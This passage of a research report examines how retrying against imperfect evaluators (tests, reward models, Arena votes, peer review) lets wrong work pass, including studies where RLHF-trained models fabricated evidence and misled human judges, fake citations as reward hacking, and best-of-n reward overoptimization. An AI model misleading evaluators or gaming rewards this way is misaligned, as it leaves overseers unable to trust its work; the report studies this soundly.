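| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% | 50% |

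The last column is this report's own calculation. In all three cases, training raised a wrong answer's chance of being accepted about as much as a second independent attempt would have. A judge who knows about a second attempt can discount it, but the trained model gained its advantage on the first attempt. Using another evaluator would not be a reliable safeguard either, because the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the setup.

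Lower effort does not explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. The model's wrong programs often passed all of the students' tests, and their tangled structure made them harder to check by reading. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

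### How far the finding holds

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. In about 88% of cases, the code cut the story so short that the model could not have worked out the answer. The scorer did not see the story at all, so the model faced no penalty for inventing an answer. When the story was cut too short, the model could improve its score only by sounding persuasive.

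Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the chatbot-vote scorer. They gave both the model and the scorer the full story, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they again shortened the model's stories and hid them from the scorer, but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the model and prompts as well as on the missing text.

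This replication did not include human evaluators, the other reading scorer or a new programming experiment. The programming setup had milder problems, as it cut short roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code. In a published reply, the original team said they had deliberately withheld the stories to imitate people without time to check a long source, and that cutting text short is common in practice.

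The experiment by Wen and colleagues is weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, because a developer would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. It is better evidence about what happens when the judge cannot check the work. The evaluators approved more wrong answers, and busy overseers often have only a few minutes to check an answer against a long source. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness in a comparison run, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. Training is less likely to teach a model to persuade when the overseer can verify results, even slowly.

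Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they point out that production systems trained on users' reactions have learned to mislead people. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines a possible everyday example. An answer with invented references looks the same as a properly sourced one until someone checks the references, which people who rate answers for training usually don't do.

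When 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, Bao and colleagues found that the scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. This preference favors different ideas with each judge, so it would mostly help a generator that tailors its work to one overseer. But scientists across fields also gave more weight to an idea's likelihood of being true than to its novelty. A generator that repeatedly submits to such judges would benefit from becoming more cautious, and a new panel would not correct for this shared preference.

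Random errors in ratings can turn into shared bias when a scorer is trained on them. Wu swapped the labels on a growing share of chatbot comparisons and trained scorers on the results. Swapping half of the labels left no information about which answer people preferred, yet the scorer still ranked answers consistently, partly by length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with the half-swapped labels. Wu then used the scorers to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With the half-swapped labels, the winning score kept rising as the number of answers grew, but a scorer trained on the original labels rated the winners no higher than answers picked at random.

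## Experiments in which a model retries until a check passes

The panel studies sent each paper to two panels at most, so the effect of a tenth attempt had to be estimated by modeling. In the experiments below, researchers controlled the number of attempts, which sometimes reached the hundreds, and measured the errors directly. But almost none used a human judge. They used software tests, an answer key or a trained scoring model to determine what passed, and people at most rechecked a sample afterwards.

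### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers later wrote a much larger set for the same tasks. The small set served as the evaluator, and the team used the large set to check whether programs that passed were correct. For HumanEval, they used at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 from one weak model that rarely passed. For MBPP, they used at least 50.

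The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. This held across model families, from early open models such as CodeGen and Vicuna to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. Even with unlimited retries, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Most of the errors came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Wrong programs that passed tended to be less readable than correct ones, with worse naming and commenting.

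To find the best number of attempts, the team shuffled each model's HumanEval programs 1,000 times and each time took the first one that passed. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and the score was zero if no program passed. The amount of computing did not affect the score, so only the risk of accepting a wrong program could make another attempt a bad idea. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown.

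A simplified version of the experiment, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, shows why. The model finds 58% of tasks easy and gets them right 87% of the time, and it gets the rest right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Out of 100 tasks, the first attempt produces 56 correct acceptances and 11 false ones. The second attempt adds 8.5 correct and 6.1 false, and the third adds 2.8 correct and 3.9 false. If a false acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and above about five times as much, the model should not try at all (own calculations). With false acceptances doing ten times as much harm, Stroebl and colleagues found that zero attempts was best for almost every model.

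The low limits do not apply to every model. For the Code Llama and Command models, errors rose more gradually with the number of attempts, and the best limit was much higher when false acceptances did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. More tasks may be moderately difficult for these models, so they keep producing correct programs on later attempts.

### What has changed with newer models

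These models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the same programs and added contest problems attempted by Llama 3 and Gemma models.

Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the small HumanEval test set more often, at a rate that rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, Iyengar's rates imply that 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's (own calculation), because the strong model writes far fewer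 wrong programs.

An evaluator's error rate therefore has to be measured again whenever the generator changes. Iyengar found a similar effect with 19 scoring models that judged mathematics answers. At a fixed acceptance threshold, 16 of them passed wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust in this way.

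Retries help only on tasks that a model sometimes solves. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on competitive programming. Ten attempts instead of one raised its contest rating from 1793 to 2334 at the medium setting, but the model still solved none of the hard problems.

For a strong 2026 model, there may be few such tasks left. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra four attempts at each of 262 reverse-engineering tasks. The model solved 191 every time, 69 sometimes and two never, for an average success rate of 88% per attempt. A perfect evaluator could have raised this to 99% by selecting the correct attempts. An evaluator that passed every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones, as in the simplified model above, would do worse. Retrying until something passed would then leave about 6% of tasks with a wrong answer, compared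 with 28% for Llama 3.1 8B on a different, easier benchmark (own calculations, treating the success rate over four attempts as the true rate). A better generator reduces the harm from retries even if the evaluator stays the same.

The number of attempts also affects how strict the evaluator should be. Iyengar analysed 22 attempts by a coding agent at each of 492 real software issues, with a language model judging the patches. When the agent had one attempt, filtering lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

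### Mathematics answers that pass late

In the experiment where Rao and colleagues found more errors among late answers, people only rechecked answers that had already passed. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program passed those whose final result matched the answer key. Three mathematicians with doctorates then rechecked 100 passing answers from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from. Two AI judges rechecked 1,000 answers from each group.

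| Who rechecked the passing answers | Wrong, 2 attempts needed | Wrong, 3–4 attempts | Wrong, 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The number of attempts needed is how many it took to get at least one passing and one failing answer. The experts' increase from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller increase from 28% to 35% could easily be (own calculation).

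The error rates the AI judges reported also roughly doubled, but from a much lower level. For answers that took five to eight attempts, one judge reported half the experts' error rate and the other a quarter. The judges reported fewer errors even though they were instructed to fail a correct result if the reasoning behind it was unsound. Someone who used them to audit answers accepted after many attempts would have seen the error rate rise but badly underestimated it. However, only one expert read each answer, so the study cannot show how consistent the experts were.

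An answer can match the key and still be bad. In one example from a Llama model, the reasoning turns into random words before ending with the expected number. The error rates overstate how often passing answers are wrong in general, because the groups leave out problems on which every answer passed.

In a separate test, Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answer keys with "0", so that any answer matching such a key was a false acceptance. Llama 3.1 8B matched 4.3% of the false keys with two attempts per problem and 28.1% with 16. If attempts were independent, the first figure would imply 30% for the second (own calculation). The close match may be partly luck, since the model is more likely to answer "0" on some problems than on others.

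The false acceptances did less damage to training than these rates suggest. The researchers used the passing and failing answers to train the model further. With the false keys included, the model trained on 16 attempts per problem ended at 19.1% accuracy, while the one trained on two fell to 12.7%. Making 16 attempts produced more errors but also about four times as much training data. With the original keys, using 16 attempts instead of two gave slightly worse results for Llama and slightly better results for two Qwen models.

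### Picking the highest score from a learned judge

The classic experiment on selecting by a learned score is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). A large scoring model took the place of the human, since people could not have supplied enough judgments. Smaller scoring models learned to imitate it, and best-of-n then chose answers by the smaller models' scores. As n grew, those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose more slowly and could eventually fall. For best-of-n, the gain in the large model's score followed the curve

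gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model usually writes, α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the smaller model's errors outweigh that benefit. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

Because d grows slowly with n, best-of-n also overshoots the peak slowly. If the peak is at n = 1,000, ten answers provide 74% of the greatest possible gain, a hundred provide 95%, and ten thousand still provide 97% (own calculations). If the curve fits their scoring model, a user who stops at a hundred loses little of the possible gain and is unlikely to do much harm.

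A later paper, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), examines when true quality declines. It proves that, under its assumptions, quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a developer who can measure it can stop as soon as it starts to drop.

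*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough estimate of where wrong answers overtake correct ones. It applies when both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores and correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores vary more:

n* ≈ exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

The μs are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and the σs are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of one. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, their top score matches the top score of correct answers at about seven answers. At 1.25 this takes about 3,000 answers, and at 1.1 it takes more than anyone could generate (own calculations). So a scorer that is somewhat erratic on wrong answers can be safe at any realistic n, while a very erratic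 one fails within a few answers.

Picking the top-scoring answer seldom did harm in the tests by Gui and colleagues, but on one set of programming tasks, three scoring models made the result worse from the second answer on. By 32 answers, correctness had fallen by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points. One of the three scoring models was Nemotron-340B, a very large model, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

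Changing how the scorer receives its input can also make correctness fall as the number of answers grows. In another of their experiments, a scorer called Tulu chose among up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem. Correctness did not clearly fall when the scorer was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, without the usual chat format, correctness peaked at four answers and was 6 points lower at 256. Hiding the question but keeping the chat format caused no clear drop, so the change of format may have mattered more than the missing question.

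Limiting the number of answers, n, helped where the scorer was faulty. For each combination of scorer and task set, Gui and colleagues chose a limit using half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, this improved correctness by 9.2 points in the six combinations with a faulty scorer but by only 0.85 points across all 65. Choosing randomly among the high-scoring answers, with better odds for higher scores, worked about as well. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried a similar method in robot control and found only a modest benefit, because the right amount of randomness depended on the kind of scoring error.

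### From automatic checks to human judges

A model that fails a unit test can pass only by submitting a different program, because the test gives the same result on unchanged code. Even then, the results are not independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that an automatic checker's errors on different answers to the same problem are correlated (ρ = 0.53). If the checker judges one answer correctly, it will probably judge the next one correctly too.

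A person may also change their mind about identical work. A generator can therefore pass human review because its work changed or because the verdict did. The experiments with tests measure only the first effect, so for the same error rate on a single attempt, they probably understate how quickly bad work gets past people, especially when a new person judges each attempt. However, a second person may catch a mistake that the first made by chance, which rerunning the same tests would never do.

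The finding that late acceptances are less trustworthy should carry over to people. It requires only that some tasks are harder than others and that the evaluator sometimes accepts bad work. How quickly trust should fall depends on how often the evaluator rejects good work. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that their tests never do this, whereas METR's maintainers approved only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. The table applies that rate to the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B and leaves everything else the same (own calculations):

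| Attempt on which an answer is first accepted | Wrong, if the evaluator accepts all good work | Wrong, if it accepts 68% of good work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 22% |
| 2 | 42% | 31% |
| 3 | 58% | 41% |
| 4 | 62% | 51% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% |

The stricter evaluator mistakenly rejects good first attempts at some easy tasks, so a second or third attempt often produces good work. If a false acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit rises from two attempts to three. By the tenth attempt, the easy tasks have already been accepted, and rejecting good work only lowers the share of the remaining acceptances that are correct.

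Tests also grade the fiftieth program the same way as the first, whereas people may remember an earlier rejection. They may also become careless, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did after many permission requests. No experiment described here let a model retry against a human evaluator while researchers independently checked the work that person accepted, so the size of these effects is unknown.

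## Many submissions in practice: leaderboards, conferences and archives

Conferences and archives receive far more submissions than a few years ago, and much of the increase comes from AI. Growth alone doesn't show that anyone is retrying, because submissions can double when people write twice as many papers or when they resubmit the same ones. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a single panel rejected 77% of papers on average, and 66% were rejected by both panels. If every rejected paper were resubmitted up to twice, the conference would receive 2.4 submissions per paper (own calculation).

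Telling retries from growth requires tracing several attempts to the same generator. Outsiders have done this most thoroughly for a leaderboard of AI chatbots.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 and ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method in sports rankings, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

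1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a score:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the votes between them, and a model 17 points ahead should win 52% (own calculations, ignoring ties).

A single vote provides little information, so a new model's score is noisy at first and settles as votes come in. Its standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

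### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names, but the site publishes scores only for publicly available models. A company can therefore do best-of-n selection with the public as the evaluator, by testing many variants and releasing the one that scores highest. Only the released variant's score will appear on the leaderboard.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count these hidden attempts. Several of them, as they disclose, worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 of the site's head-to-head battles and asked the models who had made them. Asking this also kept the researchers' votes from counting. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and seven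 from Amazon. Meta had 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

The count relies on models' answers about who trained them, which can be wrong. Several experimental models from the site's own organisers answered that OpenAI or Google had trained them. The count could also be too low, since it includes six variants from Cohere, while the organisers say they tested nine for Cohere over a slightly longer period.

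The audit documents many attempts by Meta but not what the company gained from them, because the private variants' scores never became public. To get some idea of the gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

Those scores are within each other's error margins of roughly 20 points. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the scores of two identical copies of a model will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Keeping the better of two such scores would gain a company about 6 points on average (own calculations). The leaderboard was tightly packed, with four models between the two scores, so even a little luck could move a model several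 places.

The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors (own calculation), so some of it was probably a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

### How much the best of many variants gains

The paper gives two figures for how much private testing is likely to raise the best score: about 100 points with ten variants in a summary box, and about 50 points with 20 variants in the main text and appendix. These cannot both be right under the same assumptions, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

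The appendix supports the smaller figure. It approximates the gain from testing N variants as

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and σ_noise is the standard error from a limited number of votes. In its example, σ_true is 20 points and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The formula then gives 51 points for 20 variants and 45 for ten. To gain 100 points from ten variants, σ_true would have to be about 46 (own calculations). The larger figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

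LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the claim that repeated testing can raise a score by 100 points or more. LMArena says the original plot used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the site's data. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain fades as new votes arrive.

The two sides disagree less about noise than these numbers suggest. The appendix's formula overstates the average maximum when N is small, so the table uses exact averages for normally distributed scores. It assumes 3,000 votes for each variant, and in the last two columns a σ_true of 20 (own calculations):

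| Private variants tested | Gain from identical copies, all luck | Gain from differing variants | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 39 | 4 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

Testing 50 identical copies gains 14 points, close to the organisers' 11. The larger gains require variants that differ, and then over 90% of the gain is a real improvement in how often voters prefer the model. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because the site helps companies find their best model. But a spread of 20 points is only an illustration, and nobody outside the companies and the site knows how much Meta's 27 variants differed.

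Singh and colleagues are also concerned about fairness between companies. Suppose one company's variants average 1200 and another's average 1220, with the same spread. If the first company tests ten variants and the second tests one, the first can expect a top score of about 1232 and the second 1220 (own calculation). The first company's released model would probably be more popular, as its higher rank indicates, but the ranking would be a wrong guide to which company generally makes better models. The second company might have done just as well with ten attempts.

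The two sides also disagree about who had this opportunity. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and believe only some developers knew they could test several. The organisers reply that their policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for.

Luck matters much less on the leaderboard than in conference review. With a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes per variant, scores from two independent sets of voters would correlate at 0.91, compared with about 0.56 for NeurIPS panels (own calculation). Individual voters are noisy, but their errors mostly cancel over thousands of votes.

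### Learning what voters like

Combining many votes does not remove a preference that most voters share. Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a special version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference." They then added the version Meta had released to the public.

Testing more variants also gives a company more information about voters. When Singh and colleagues went from one private variant to three, they collected more than three times as many voter prompts. Some prompts also recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025.

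To test how much such data might help, the team trained three versions of a small model. The version trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed rival on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. It scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test, than the version without Arena data, so it had improved on this kind of prompt but not in general.

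LMArena points out that an AI judge decided those comparisons, so they do not show how many more human votes the model would win. But they do suggest how repeated attempts could help beyond luck, since submitters can learn something about the evaluator from each attempt and use it in the next version.

### What the leaderboard changed

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants before release and receive the results privately. They can also withdraw an unreleased variant before its test is complete. But once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop, and it publishes the model's score whatever the result.

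The policy now deals with lucky scores more directly. If a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 the organisers had planned to do this only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies to any anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

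New votes remove more of a lucky gain in score if the site discards the old votes. Suppose a company picks the best of 27 identical copies of a model after 3,000 votes each, gaining 13 points by luck. After another 2,000 votes, about 8 of those points remain if the site pools all the votes, and none on average if it counts only the new ones (own calculation).

Arena now also shows a range beside each model's rank, from the best to the worst rank that the error margins allow. Two identical copies a few places apart would probably have overlapping ranges, so a reader could see that the order between them meant little.

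### Near-identical papers at ICLR

The most direct report of multiple attempts with conference papers comes from ICLR. During review for its 2026 conference, ICLR said it knew of "possible cases" in which authors had submitted several slightly different versions of one paper without mentioning the others. Some of these versions may have been AI paraphrases. ICLR gave no count and did not say whether reviewers had accepted any of them.

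An author who submits three versions of a paper at once gets three verdicts in one round, without the delay that usually discourages retrying. If three separate panels judged the versions and nobody noticed the duplication, a median paper's chance of at least one acceptance would rise from 13% to 34% under the normal model fitted to NeurIPS (own calculation).

A panel that receives only one version of a paper is unlikely to notice the others. Someone has to compare submissions across the whole conference, which outsiders can do at ICLR because it publishes submissions and reviews. ICLR thanked members of the research community for finding some problems with AI-generated papers and reviews this way, and said that certain issues are visible only at scale.

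### Authors who submit many papers

ICLR's figures suggest that submitting many different papers does not raise an author's success rate. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to the 2026 conference. ICLR reports that many of these authors had acceptance rates well below the conference's average, and that none had more than 20 papers accepted.

Authors who submit more papers can get more acceptances even if their success rate is lower. If a conference accepts 30% of papers, an author with five typical papers can expect 1.5 acceptances. An author with 25 papers and half the usual success rate can expect 3.75, though reviewers read twice as many papers for each one they accept (own illustration). ICLR's figures therefore count against the claim that reviewers are so noisy that quality no longer matters, but they don't show that authors can't gain by submitting more.

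Papers with no author qualified to review for the conference also did worse than average at ICLR 2026. They made up about 20% of submissions. Organisers rejected a quarter of them without full review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Around 40% of the whole group had authors who had submitted more than one such paper.

According to ICLR, many of these papers clearly involved poor or AI-generated content, but others were excellent. The group also includes newcomers and researchers from other fields, so its low acceptance rate doesn't show how often AI-written work is accepted. ICLR has since limited how many papers each author may submit.

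These figures describe different papers submitted in one year, and ICLR did not report how many had already been rejected elsewhere. It does mention junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that they are resubmitting after poor reviews. Some resubmissions correct a reviewer's mistake, so even a full count of them would not measure abuse.

### AI-written papers sent to human reviewers

A few teams have openly submitted AI-written papers to find out how reviewers treat them. In the best-known test, The AI Scientist's developers worked with the organisers of an ICLR 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better," to submit three papers generated entirely by the automated research system described earlier. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*.

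*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that one of the three papers scored above the acceptance threshold. Its scores of 6, 7 and 6 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned because an AI system had written it. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the developers said that none of their three papers met the main conference's standard. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* also reports that people chose the most promising papers to submit. The success rate of one in three therefore applies only to selected papers, and the rate for everything the system wrote was probably lower.

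The sample is too small to say how the system compared with human authors. If each of three typical workshop papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, about two would get in on average, but there would be a 22% chance that at most one did (own calculation). This result could easily have come from a system as good as the typical author or from a much worse one whose developers picked its best work.

Choosing which papers to submit is a form of best-of-n, with the developers as a first evaluator. This can spare reviewers from reading weak papers, but it also makes a reported success rate hard to interpret unless the developers say how many papers they discarded.

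The two larger tests from 2026 described earlier had very different results. Hardly any of the rated papers from Tang and colleagues' system reached the acceptance threshold, while reviewers rated ScientistTwo's papers as highly as accepted human ones. The acceptance rate of one AI system, including an older one such as The AI Scientist-v2, is therefore a poor guide to another's.

### A surge in papers at arXiv

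Submissions have recently grown fastest at archives that do not use full peer review. arXiv is a free archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has judged them. Volunteer moderators check only whether a paper meets the archive's basic standards.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports the archive's own submission counts, which were 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly count roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. In September 2026 the archive also received almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions.

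Data & Society, an American research institute, reports about 26,000 submissions in September 2025, so nearly three quarters of the two-year rise came after that month (own calculation). Submissions to the archive's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

Boboris says AI tools are contributing to the growth, partly by making research faster. Before these tools, the time needed to write a paper limited how many an author could produce, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded that limit. Avasthi objects to treating the higher volume as a problem in itself. A researcher with AI tools and automated laboratory equipment can sometimes get from a question to a result in days instead of months, so more papers may partly reflect more science.

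ICLR notes that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI systems could contribute much to papers, as many newcomers joined the field. Such growth would strain reviewers even if every author submitted just one good paper and never resubmitted it.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). The archive is also receiving more "salami" papers, in which authors divide one study into several articles. This gives an author several verdicts on one piece of research, but each covers a different part, so it is not the same as retrying a rejected paper.

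The blog Economist Writing Every Day quotes Steinn Sigurðsson, the archive's scientific director, as saying that the archive introduced tougher penalties for careless AI use largely to stop newcomers and "bad actors" from "trying repeatedly." This is good evidence that staff were worried about repeated attempts, but it does not show how many authors made them or how often a rejected paper later got in.

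Data & Society reports that rejection rates at the archive have also climbed sharply since 2023, after a long period when they were low and stable. More weak papers may be arriving, the same ones may be returning, or moderators may have become stricter. Higher rejection rates could in turn cause more retries.

Moderators probably also find each paper harder to judge. Good writing used to be a rough sign of good work, and moderators could check for it by skimming the abstract. AI systems now produce polished papers, full of citations, that turn out to be meaningless when read carefully. If most moderators still trust fluent writing, they share a bias. Those who distrust it will make a different mistake and reject good papers whose authors used AI to improve their English.

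The archive has responded by limiting how many papers each person can submit. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while the archive works out what authors with advanced AI tools should be allowed to do.

### Acceptance by number of attempts

No published field data yet show how the chance of acceptance for AI work changes with the number of attempts. The leaderboard audit counted variants without access to their scores. ICLR reported duplicate papers but not how many there were or what happened to them, and the archive publishes its total submissions without identifying retries.

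A useful record would link every version of a work, give the verdict on each, and include an independent check of the quality of the version that was eventually accepted. In the beta model fitted to NeurIPS, the average chance of acceptance for unchanged papers falls from 23% on the first attempt to 7% on the fifth. If AI papers still had a 23% chance on the fifth attempt, their authors might be using rejections to improve the work, or they might be learning what reviewers like. The verdicts alone could not distinguish between these explanations, so the separate quality check would be necessary.

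Some of the necessary data already exists. ICLR's public archive would let researchers match a rejected paper with a similar one submitted the next year, although it would miss submissions to other conferences, as well as papers whose authors hid their use of AI. Many open-source projects keep rejected patches public, so researchers could count how many versions a coding agent submitted before a maintainer merged one, and test whether the merged code worked.

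The leaderboard's organisers could answer part of the question most easily, because they have every private score and the later votes on released models. They could compare each winning variant's lead over the other variants before release with its lead in new votes afterwards. The whole lead should disappear if the variants were effectively identical, but about 91% of it should remain if their true scores had a spread of 20 points (own calculation, assuming 3,000 votes per variant and no change in what voters ask).

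## Rules on attempts: caps, prices and records of past verdicts

Conferences, journals and funders have restricted submissions without waiting for field data. A cap lowers n, the number of attempts in the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A price lets the generator choose n but makes each attempt cost something. With a record of past verdicts, a new panel no longer gives the work an independent chance of acceptance.

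### Five caps on submissions

NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 grant applications in a single round, and limited each investigator to six a year. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions* lists the rule as still in effect.

Four more caps followed in 2026. ICLR set one for its 2027 conference, and arXiv introduced another on October 1. ACL Rolling Review, a shared review service for computational linguistics conferences, began capping submissions the same month. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) took effect on November 4, after one scholar sent the journal six manuscripts in four months.

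| Organization | Limit per person | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 20 papers per conference, of which only one may lack an author qualified to review | Every paper that names the person as an author |
| arXiv | Two papers per calendar month, with at most three active at once | Papers the person submits, including rejected ones |
| ACL Rolling Review | 20 papers per review cycle, at most five as first or joint first author | Every paper that names the person as an author |
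| American Journal of Political Science | Three papers in any 12 months, plus one more per calendar year on request | Every paper that names the person as an author |
| NIH | Six applications per calendar year | Applications the person leads, including resubmissions |

The arXiv limit ignores papers that a coauthor submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on the social network Mathstodon.

Most of these rules count a person's submissions, whereas n counts the attempts at one piece of work. Someone with a single weak paper can use the whole allowance on it, which would allow six attempts a year at NIH and 24 at arXiv. If each attempt had the 13% chance that the normal model gives a median NeurIPS paper, the chance of at least one success would be 34% in three attempts (the political science journal's limit), 57% in six and 96% in 24 (own calculations, for illustration, since these organizations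 have different standards from NeurIPS). Authors can also take a rejected paper to another venue, where the count starts again.

ACL Rolling Review also limits attempts at the same work, based on the overall score its area chairs give each paper. A paper that scores 1.5 must skip the next cycle. One that scores 1 can never be resubmitted, although a later passage in the same rules seems to allow resubmission after a thorough rewrite.

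### Whether caps keep out weak work

A cap might seem likely to discourage authors from submitting weak papers. In the game from *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, it does not. Recall that acceptance is worth V to an author, a lesser outlet that takes everything is worth 1, and each round of delay multiplies the value by η. An author on their last permitted attempt can still use the lesser outlet a round later if the conference rejects the paper. With an acceptance chance of P, the attempt is worthwhile if

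PV + (1 − P)η > 1

This rearranges to P > (1 − η)/(V − η), the same cutoff as without a cap. With V = 5 and η = 0.7, the cutoff is 7%. Working backwards from the last attempt gives the same cutoff for every earlier attempt, so a cap of any size leaves the weakest paper that authors submit unchanged.

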